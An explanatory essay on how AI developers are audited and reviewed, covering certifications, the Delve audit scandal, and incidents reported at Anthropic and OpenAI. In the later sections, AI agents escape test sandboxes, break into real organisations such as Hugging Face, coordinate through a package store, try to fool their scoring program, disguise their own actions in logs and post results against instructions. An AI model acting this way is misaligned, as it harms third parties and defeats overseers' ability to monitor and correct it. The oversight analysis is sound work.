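Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, that its AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. It presents such certificates as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". It also says that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that customers can find the resulting documents in its Trust Center. OpenAI has advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO security certificates for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Google has SOC 2 reports and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate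 for its cloud services.

The entry on Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't specify which models, teams or controls the certificate covers, so it doesn't show whether an auditor has checked the company's controls on dangerous capabilities. The standard doesn't settle the question either. It requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and choose controls for them, drawing on a list of 38 that covers matters such as assigning responsibility, documenting data and assessing a system's impact. The list doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how many forbidden requests a filter must block. A developer could include its biological-weapons filter in the audited system, and the auditor might then ask whether someone is responsible for the filter and reviews it. To find out whether that happened, a customer would need the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability",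 in which the company lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving others out.

A SOC 2 report on security is even less likely to help, because its criteria are mainly about keeping intruders out of systems and protecting customers' data. If a paying customer logs in properly and the model helps them with a weapon, there has been no break-in or data leak. The safety filter that failed would matter to the auditor only if the company had included it in the system under audit or in its commitments to customers.

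Security audits and safety frameworks overlap on the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Anthropic says that its models are behind controls that check each user's access and require two people to act. An accounting firm could test these controls much as it tests access to a payroll system. It is unclear whether any developer's SOC 2 report covers the weights of its most capable models, so there is no good public evidence that an existing certificate covers any developer's controls on dangerous capabilities.

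Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules on who may perform them, but a narrow scope would mislead customers whoever did the audit.

### Certified in September, breached in November

Payment-card security is a useful test of how long an audit conclusion lasts, because the audited companies can't rewrite the standard, which removes one of the difficulties that AI auditors face. Companies that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies created and enforce through contracts. Large merchants undergo a yearly assessment, often by an outside assessor whom they choose and pay.

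The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. In November, intruders entered its network with login details stolen from a heating and air-conditioning contractor and installed malware on its tills. They took about 40 million card numbers before Target removed the malware in mid-December. Target's security systems had raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time.

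The card industry usually responds to such cases by saying that the company had fallen out of compliance by the time of the breach. In 2009 Ellen Richey, a senior risk executive at Visa, said that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant when the breach occurred. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches, said the same in 2015 of the breaches it had investigated over the previous ten years.

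Verizon's other figures make such lapses plausible. It reported in 2015 that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. In its later reports, the share fully compliant at an interim check was 55% for 2016, 28% for 2019 and 43% for 2020. These companies were Verizon's own clients, and Verizon sells help with compliance. The figures also overstate how many companies had a dangerous gap, because a company that misses one of several hundred requirements counts as non-compliant. Even so, a certificate was evidently a poor guide to whether a company met the whole standard six months later.

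Low compliance also weakens the industry's reply, since most breached companies would be non-compliant even if compliance offered no protection. But low compliance alone can't easily explain why none of them was compliant. If 28.6% of companies are compliant at any time and compliance makes no difference to the risk, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant is 0.714^10, or about 3%. Compliance probably does protect companies to some extent, but investigators who know that a breach occurred probably also look harder and find gaps that the yearly assessor would have missed or excused. This extra scrutiny makes the industry's reply nearly impossible to refute, because investigators will almost always find some requirement that the breached company wasn't meeting.

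How to prevent another theft of card numbers like the one at Target depends on whether its controls lapsed after September or the assessor overlooked a weakness. More frequent checks would help with lapses, but an assessor who overlooks a weakness in an annual check may also overlook it in quarterly ones.

### The allegations against Delve

All of these audits depend on somebody independent having examined real evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of companies obtain reports without such an examination. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) put Delve's valuation at $300 million. Much of Delve's appeal was its promise to make companies compliant in days.

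In *Delve*, the critic DeepDelver (2026) claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have investigated with people at other clients after an email told them that Delve had leaked their audit reports. DeepDelver alleged that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, gave every customer the same ready-made list of risks, and could publish a web page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms presented as American were overseas operations that signed whatever they received.

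*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, summarises the figures from the leaked reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 shared the same standard text. All 259 Type 2 reports had the same conclusion from the auditor and the same typing error in a sentence stating that there had been no security incidents.

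Delve's founders denied the allegations and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots, The Tech reported. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and that the similarities come from standard industry templates.

Templates could explain identical opinions, since auditors use prescribed wording for those. DeepDelver also claims that the same meaningless string of letters appeared as test data in the reports of 259 unrelated companies, which templates explain less well. If the leaked copies are genuine, that would be strong evidence that nobody had read the reports carefully. The absence of any incidents should also have raised suspicion. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to question a record of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations.

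Much less has been established about Delve than has been alleged. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve promised to drop substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. This amounts to admitting that some of the audit firms were not good enough, but it does not establish that Delve fabricated evidence or that any auditor knowingly signed a false report.

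The case may have a thin link to frontier AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a security breach that may have exposed customers' data. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that makes the unproven claim that Mercor and two of its vendors, Delve and the software supplier LiteLLM, negligently failed to protect personal information. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) traces the incident to malicious code that an intruder inserted into LiteLLM's software, which even a careful audit of Mercor might have missed. But developers do rely on such audits. Anthropic requires vendors that handle its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certificates, so a worthless audit report on a vendor could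 weaken Anthropic's own security even if no one at Anthropic did anything wrong.

DeepDelver also admits that its author's company adopted Delve's standard policies knowing that they described measures the company didn't have, because rewriting them would have taken too long. An honest auditor would have had to discover this without the company's help.

The accounting profession's main check on such audits is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work by reading working papers and interviewing staff. Reviewers must include SOC 2 audits among those they examine, according to AICPA & CIMA. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has identified a risk that firms doing large numbers of SOC 2 audits through outside software platforms will produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.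 A reviewer who reads only one client's file may miss the repetition, which shows up only when several files are compared.

The compliance firm CertPro reported that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026. The AICPA has also drafted stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment for the audits themselves, but had not issued a final version by 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

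### Retesting AI agents every quarter

The AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Desai describes their joint offering as a SOC 2 audit paired with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard. An accounting firm examines the audited company's controls, and technical testers check how the agent behaves.

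AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to Schellman, Desai's firm, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with further tests every quarter. In its partnership with Schellman, AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. The scenarios include attempts to make an agent ignore its safeguards, and running them comes close to re-performing a control.

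If a test always catches a fault that is present, no undetected fault could last much more than three months under quarterly testing, compared with a year under annual testing. Shorter faults would still often escape. If a fault begins at a random time and lasts *d* days, and tests take place every *T* days, where *T* is longer than *d*, the chance that a test falls within the fault is *d*/*T*. For a safeguard that is off for 30 days, that is 33% with quarterly tests and 8% with annual ones. For one that is off for eleven days, it is 12% and 3%. If the company knows the test dates in advance, it can make sure everything is switched on, as the plants in Gujarat could.

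AIUC's independence is also open to question. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates, whereas outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The company under audit chooses its auditor. AIUC has some reason to be strict because it sells insurance and could lose money if an agent it insures fails, but it also earns more by certifying more agents. Certified companies can influence the standard too. When KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its AI systems, it also announced that it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, whose members help shape the standards.

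AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products to submit. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which all sell AI products to businesses, among the other certified companies. A frontier developer could submit a customer-service agent and pass every quarterly test even if the monitor was broken on an unreleased model used only by its researchers.

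## Anthropic: eleven months without a filter, and outside reviews of its risk reports

Anthropic's certificates don't show how well it controls dangerous capabilities, so outsiders depend mainly on the company's own Risk Reports. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in one of these reports that its biological-weapons filter had not been running for about 50,000 contractors over eleven months. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, has reviewed parts of these reports but has not published a review of the part about biological weapons.

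### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, requires the company to publish Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets rules on who is told about a failure.

| What Anthropic must report | Who hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones, from the controls described in the last Risk Report | The public, apart from redactions | Generally in the next Risk Report, due every three to six months |
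| Staff reports that the company may have broken the policy | The Board, whether or not the reports prove correct | Every quarter |
| A confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | The Board; the public only if Anthropic chooses | Promptly |

Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy and which risks are material, though its staff have some power to challenge those decisions. They can report a suspected breach anonymously and without going through the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic must also show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice an omission.

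Anthropic must hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time, but wouldn't judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

Anthropic is required to get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are both met. It must have concluded that a model in the report can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the published version must leave out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first condition as a very high bar. Neither condition concerns control failures, so Anthropic could discover that all its filters had been off for a year without having to ask an outsider to investigate.

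If a full review takes place, the reviewer gets the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish anything except confidential information. However, the policy doesn't entitle the reviewer to a list of every control failure management has found, whereas a listed company must give its auditor such a list.

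Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand an outside review. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

### How the policy changed in 2026

Anthropic's Board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Three of the changes affect what an outside reviewer could count as a failure.

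The February rewrite dropped a promise to bring the risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a significant lead or strong evidence that its relevant competitors have contained the risk. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. A reviewer who found inadequate safeguards in 2025 could have said that Anthropic had broken its promise. To say so now, the reviewer would also have to establish how far behind the competitors were or how well they had contained the risk.

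In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. The new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts they would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic now says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold, which would have been much harder to say of the old one.

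The July version narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Under its wording, Anthropic wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools doubled its pace of progress while research became hard enough to halve it, because the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect an acceleration later. But crossing the same threshold also makes a full outside review compulsory, so narrowing it can postpone the review.

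Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes, which lets outsiders see that the thresholds moved. The company also says that outside bodies should eventually decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

### The gap in the biological-weapons filter

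In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block biological-weapons requests. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, and Anthropic uses the ratings in training. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

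The cause was a flag, a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor who sampled the logs would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so letting some people bypass the classifiers was not in itself a breach. Since October 2024, the policy had required access controls and monitoring for these users instead. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors couldn't have stopped even the least sophisticated people its policy is concerned with. It wrote that before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of them, for example in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

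Anthropic reported a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told it that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

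Anthropic closed the classifier gap in April and publicly disclosed it on 14 August, in its first Risk Report since February. Anthropic's policy allows a delay of this length.

### From 1,197 transcripts to 62

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the missing filter, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, look for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

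| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with both potentially dangerous and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

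This is reasonable evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Anthropic itself considered a red-teaming job a likely way in for a threat actor. Staff read in full the 62 transcripts where red-teaming could not serve as a cover story, but only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

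The result also depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples among the real conversations and counting how many the model found. An outside checker could do the same if Anthropic gave it access to the transcripts.

Anthropic also corrected its February report. It admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" when it wrote that report, and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed at the time from "very low" to "low". It raised the rating even though it had found no misuse, and a financial auditor would have done the same. Nobody outside the company appears to have forced the correction. Anthropic added that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

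### Who checked the repair

In August, Anthropic published one review with the report, but its own model, Mythos 5, wrote it. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Mythos 5 described the section it had reviewed as candid and largely faithful, and noted its own conflict of interest. It also said part of the text was more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them.

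These criticisms are useful, and few outsiders could have read so much internal material so quickly. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could see, and decided what to do with its criticisms.

METR later reviewed two other sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk that models pursue harmful goals of their own. The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's other review, published in November, covered automated research. No outside body appears to have published a check of whether the classifiers now run on the contractors' traffic, or whether any other route carries the same flag.

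### A survey of sixteen employees

METR had also reviewed one section of the February report, and that review shows what an outside reader can find without testing a control. It was METR's third review of an Anthropic report. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025).

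In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail.

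The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which covered both 45% and zero, so the answers alone couldn't show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

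Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied a high risk, so answers from any who had misread the question and implied too low a risk would have stayed in the total. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

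METR also objected to the survey's wording. The survey began with a statement that employees' answers would help decide whether Anthropic had reached its next safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents and an option below 1%.

METR's broader objection was that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress might accelerate enough to be dangerous, and a survey about replacing employees wouldn't detect it.

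Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That is more useful to know than the fact that METR agreed, because Anthropic will have to decide whether to release its next model without months of public use to draw on.

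### A review of corrections not yet made

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The original covered the February report as it stood, and the updated version covered the report as METR expected it to read after Anthropic's corrections. METR published both in May and advised readers to use the original.

METR removed two objections from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix both issues. The significant one was that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and the minor one was that it had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. In the updated version, METR therefore states that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

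The updated version falls well short of an accounting re-audit because METR was judging a correction that Anthropic had not yet published. Anyone who read only the updated version would have thought the problem was solved, even though the public report still contained it.

METR kept the original available, listed the differences, and promised another update if Anthropic's changes affected its opinion. An earlier METR review, of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, also came in two versions. In that case, however, Anthropic had already sent METR a revised document on 3 March, so METR could read the new text.

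Even a proper re-audit of the February corrections would have been small, because they concerned only the description of the survey. The survey would still have lacked a low-probability option, used leading wording and relied on 16 people. To fix those problems, Anthropic would have had to run a better survey and let METR see the results.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism in advance, and readers can't tell when that has happened. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

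### Unauthorised access during evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed a different failure. While being tested for hacking ability, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test environment, which an outside partner had built, was supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

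In one case, Claude published a malicious software package. A security company's system automatically installed the package to scan it, and Claude's code stole login details from the system, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. At one point, the model identified an account it had entered as unconnected with the exercise, and stopped.

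Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The earliest of the three dated from April. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to the company that Anthropic had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. He also criticised the company for withholding the logs, and asked whether it could now confirm that there were no others.

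A week after his letter, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had originally searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it had overlooked a set that belonged among them. It noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR's outside investigation, and so found the missed incident before METR had examined the evidence.

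Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. This is some evidence that the method works, although Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. Third-party evaluations were the biggest gap. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human.

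In the same post, Anthropic disclosed that automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, some of which might have taught models to cheat, but human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. As a result, those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The monitors had worked as designed, so the failure was in the human review, and better monitors wouldn't have prevented it.

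Outsiders contributed to most of these discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, the work for METR exposed the fourth incident, and someone outside the company reported the contractors' stolen access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing what it found, but it would probably have found less without this outside input.

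### METR's investigation and the next compulsory review

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by 8 November 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced the agreement.

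METR published two other reports on Anthropic on 5 November, about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) notes that this work is separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment for its assessments but receives model access and free usage from the companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

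METR had far more access than in the spring, and Anthropic no longer had a general veto, only the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster.

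The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's findings could soon make a full outside review compulsory. Under the July policy, Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic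 had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate is close enough to two that reasonable people could disagree, and the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands.

If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, and the next Risk Report is as heavily redacted as METR's assessment, outside reviewers will have to examine every section, including the one on biological weapons. The Trust could have requested such a review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) thought the Trust should at least request one next time. There is no public sign that it has made a request since, and McCandlish said it was Anthropic that had started the work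 with METR.

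## OpenAI: escaped agents, a flawed monitor and assessors inside the company

In July 2026, Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had just disclosed one by its agents. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack, but neither company knew at first that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI has since let outside researchers study the attack and the company's internal monitoring. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, and California sued it the same day.

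### From the first alert to disclosure

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still fetch software from an internal package store, and they escaped through it.

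In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other messages in the package store. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access, and more warnings followed.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
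|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the package store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, repaired it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
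| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face login details | Told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

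Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the stolen login details replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI's staff did not connect the two cases until then.

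OpenAI then told Hugging Face within the day and published a first account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). But 23 days had passed since the alert of 27 June, and nine since the break-in began. A reporting deadline that runs from the day a company discovers or confirms an incident, like those of the NRC and the FTC, would not have shortened that delay.

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and the responders identified the right test. The mistakes were letting the test continue and mishandling the information afterwards. When OpenAI repaired the package store in early July, the leaders of its incident response didn't realise that agents had been using the store to work together, although the responders had discovered this a week earlier. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used to take over the store, but the agents found another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered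 an earlier response".

OpenAI also ran the test without the guardrails it uses on its released products, which it says would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A filter that blocked hacking would have spoiled the test, but a monitor could have raised an alarm without doing so.

### Six days on site

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. The researchers expected to spend two days on site but spent six, between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI asked them back twice. The second time, OpenAI wanted to give them more complete data after they had pointed out gaps.

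Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

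The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and couldn't read them all, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones reported that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The number of messages is therefore more trustworthy than findings that depend on interpreting them, such as the estimate that about 60% of the traffic at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face.

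Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had disguised some of their own actions in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. Auditors of AI agents may therefore need records that the agents can't access, whereas auditors of a bank or a power station can usually assume that the equipment isn't editing its own logs.

OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims. The public therefore has only the company's account of how staff handled the alerts in June and July, which is the part of these events most relevant to whether its controls work.

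OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to the researchers, it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. The researchers admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

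A LessWrong commenter argued that reports like *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and could refuse access next time. That goes too far, since the researchers published a damaging account and said where they had paraphrased or left things out. But the point about future access is hard to answer, because METR depends on developers' goodwill for its next investigation, and its researchers say this influenced how they wrote up the last one.

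### Slower disclosures and the September framework

Hugging Face noticed that it had been attacked, but OpenAI took longer to disclose incidents that no victim had announced. On 20 July it revealed that an unreleased model had posted its test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. This had happened at least ten weeks earlier, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In the meantime, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

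OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to California's complaint, which IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists this case among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. If that order is right, the public learned of the case at least three weeks after it happened.

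In another case, outsiders discovered what OpenAI's agents had done before the company disclosed it. Starting in May, the agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but hadn't gone public while they dealt with the Hugging Face case.

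The story came out on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

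OpenAI published the framework on 16 September and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. That would be a change from how it handled the wiki, where the harm was small and the meaning unclear. The principle is also more demanding than Anthropic's promise to report "noteworthy" deviations, because under it a company should disclose an event even when it doubts that the event matters.

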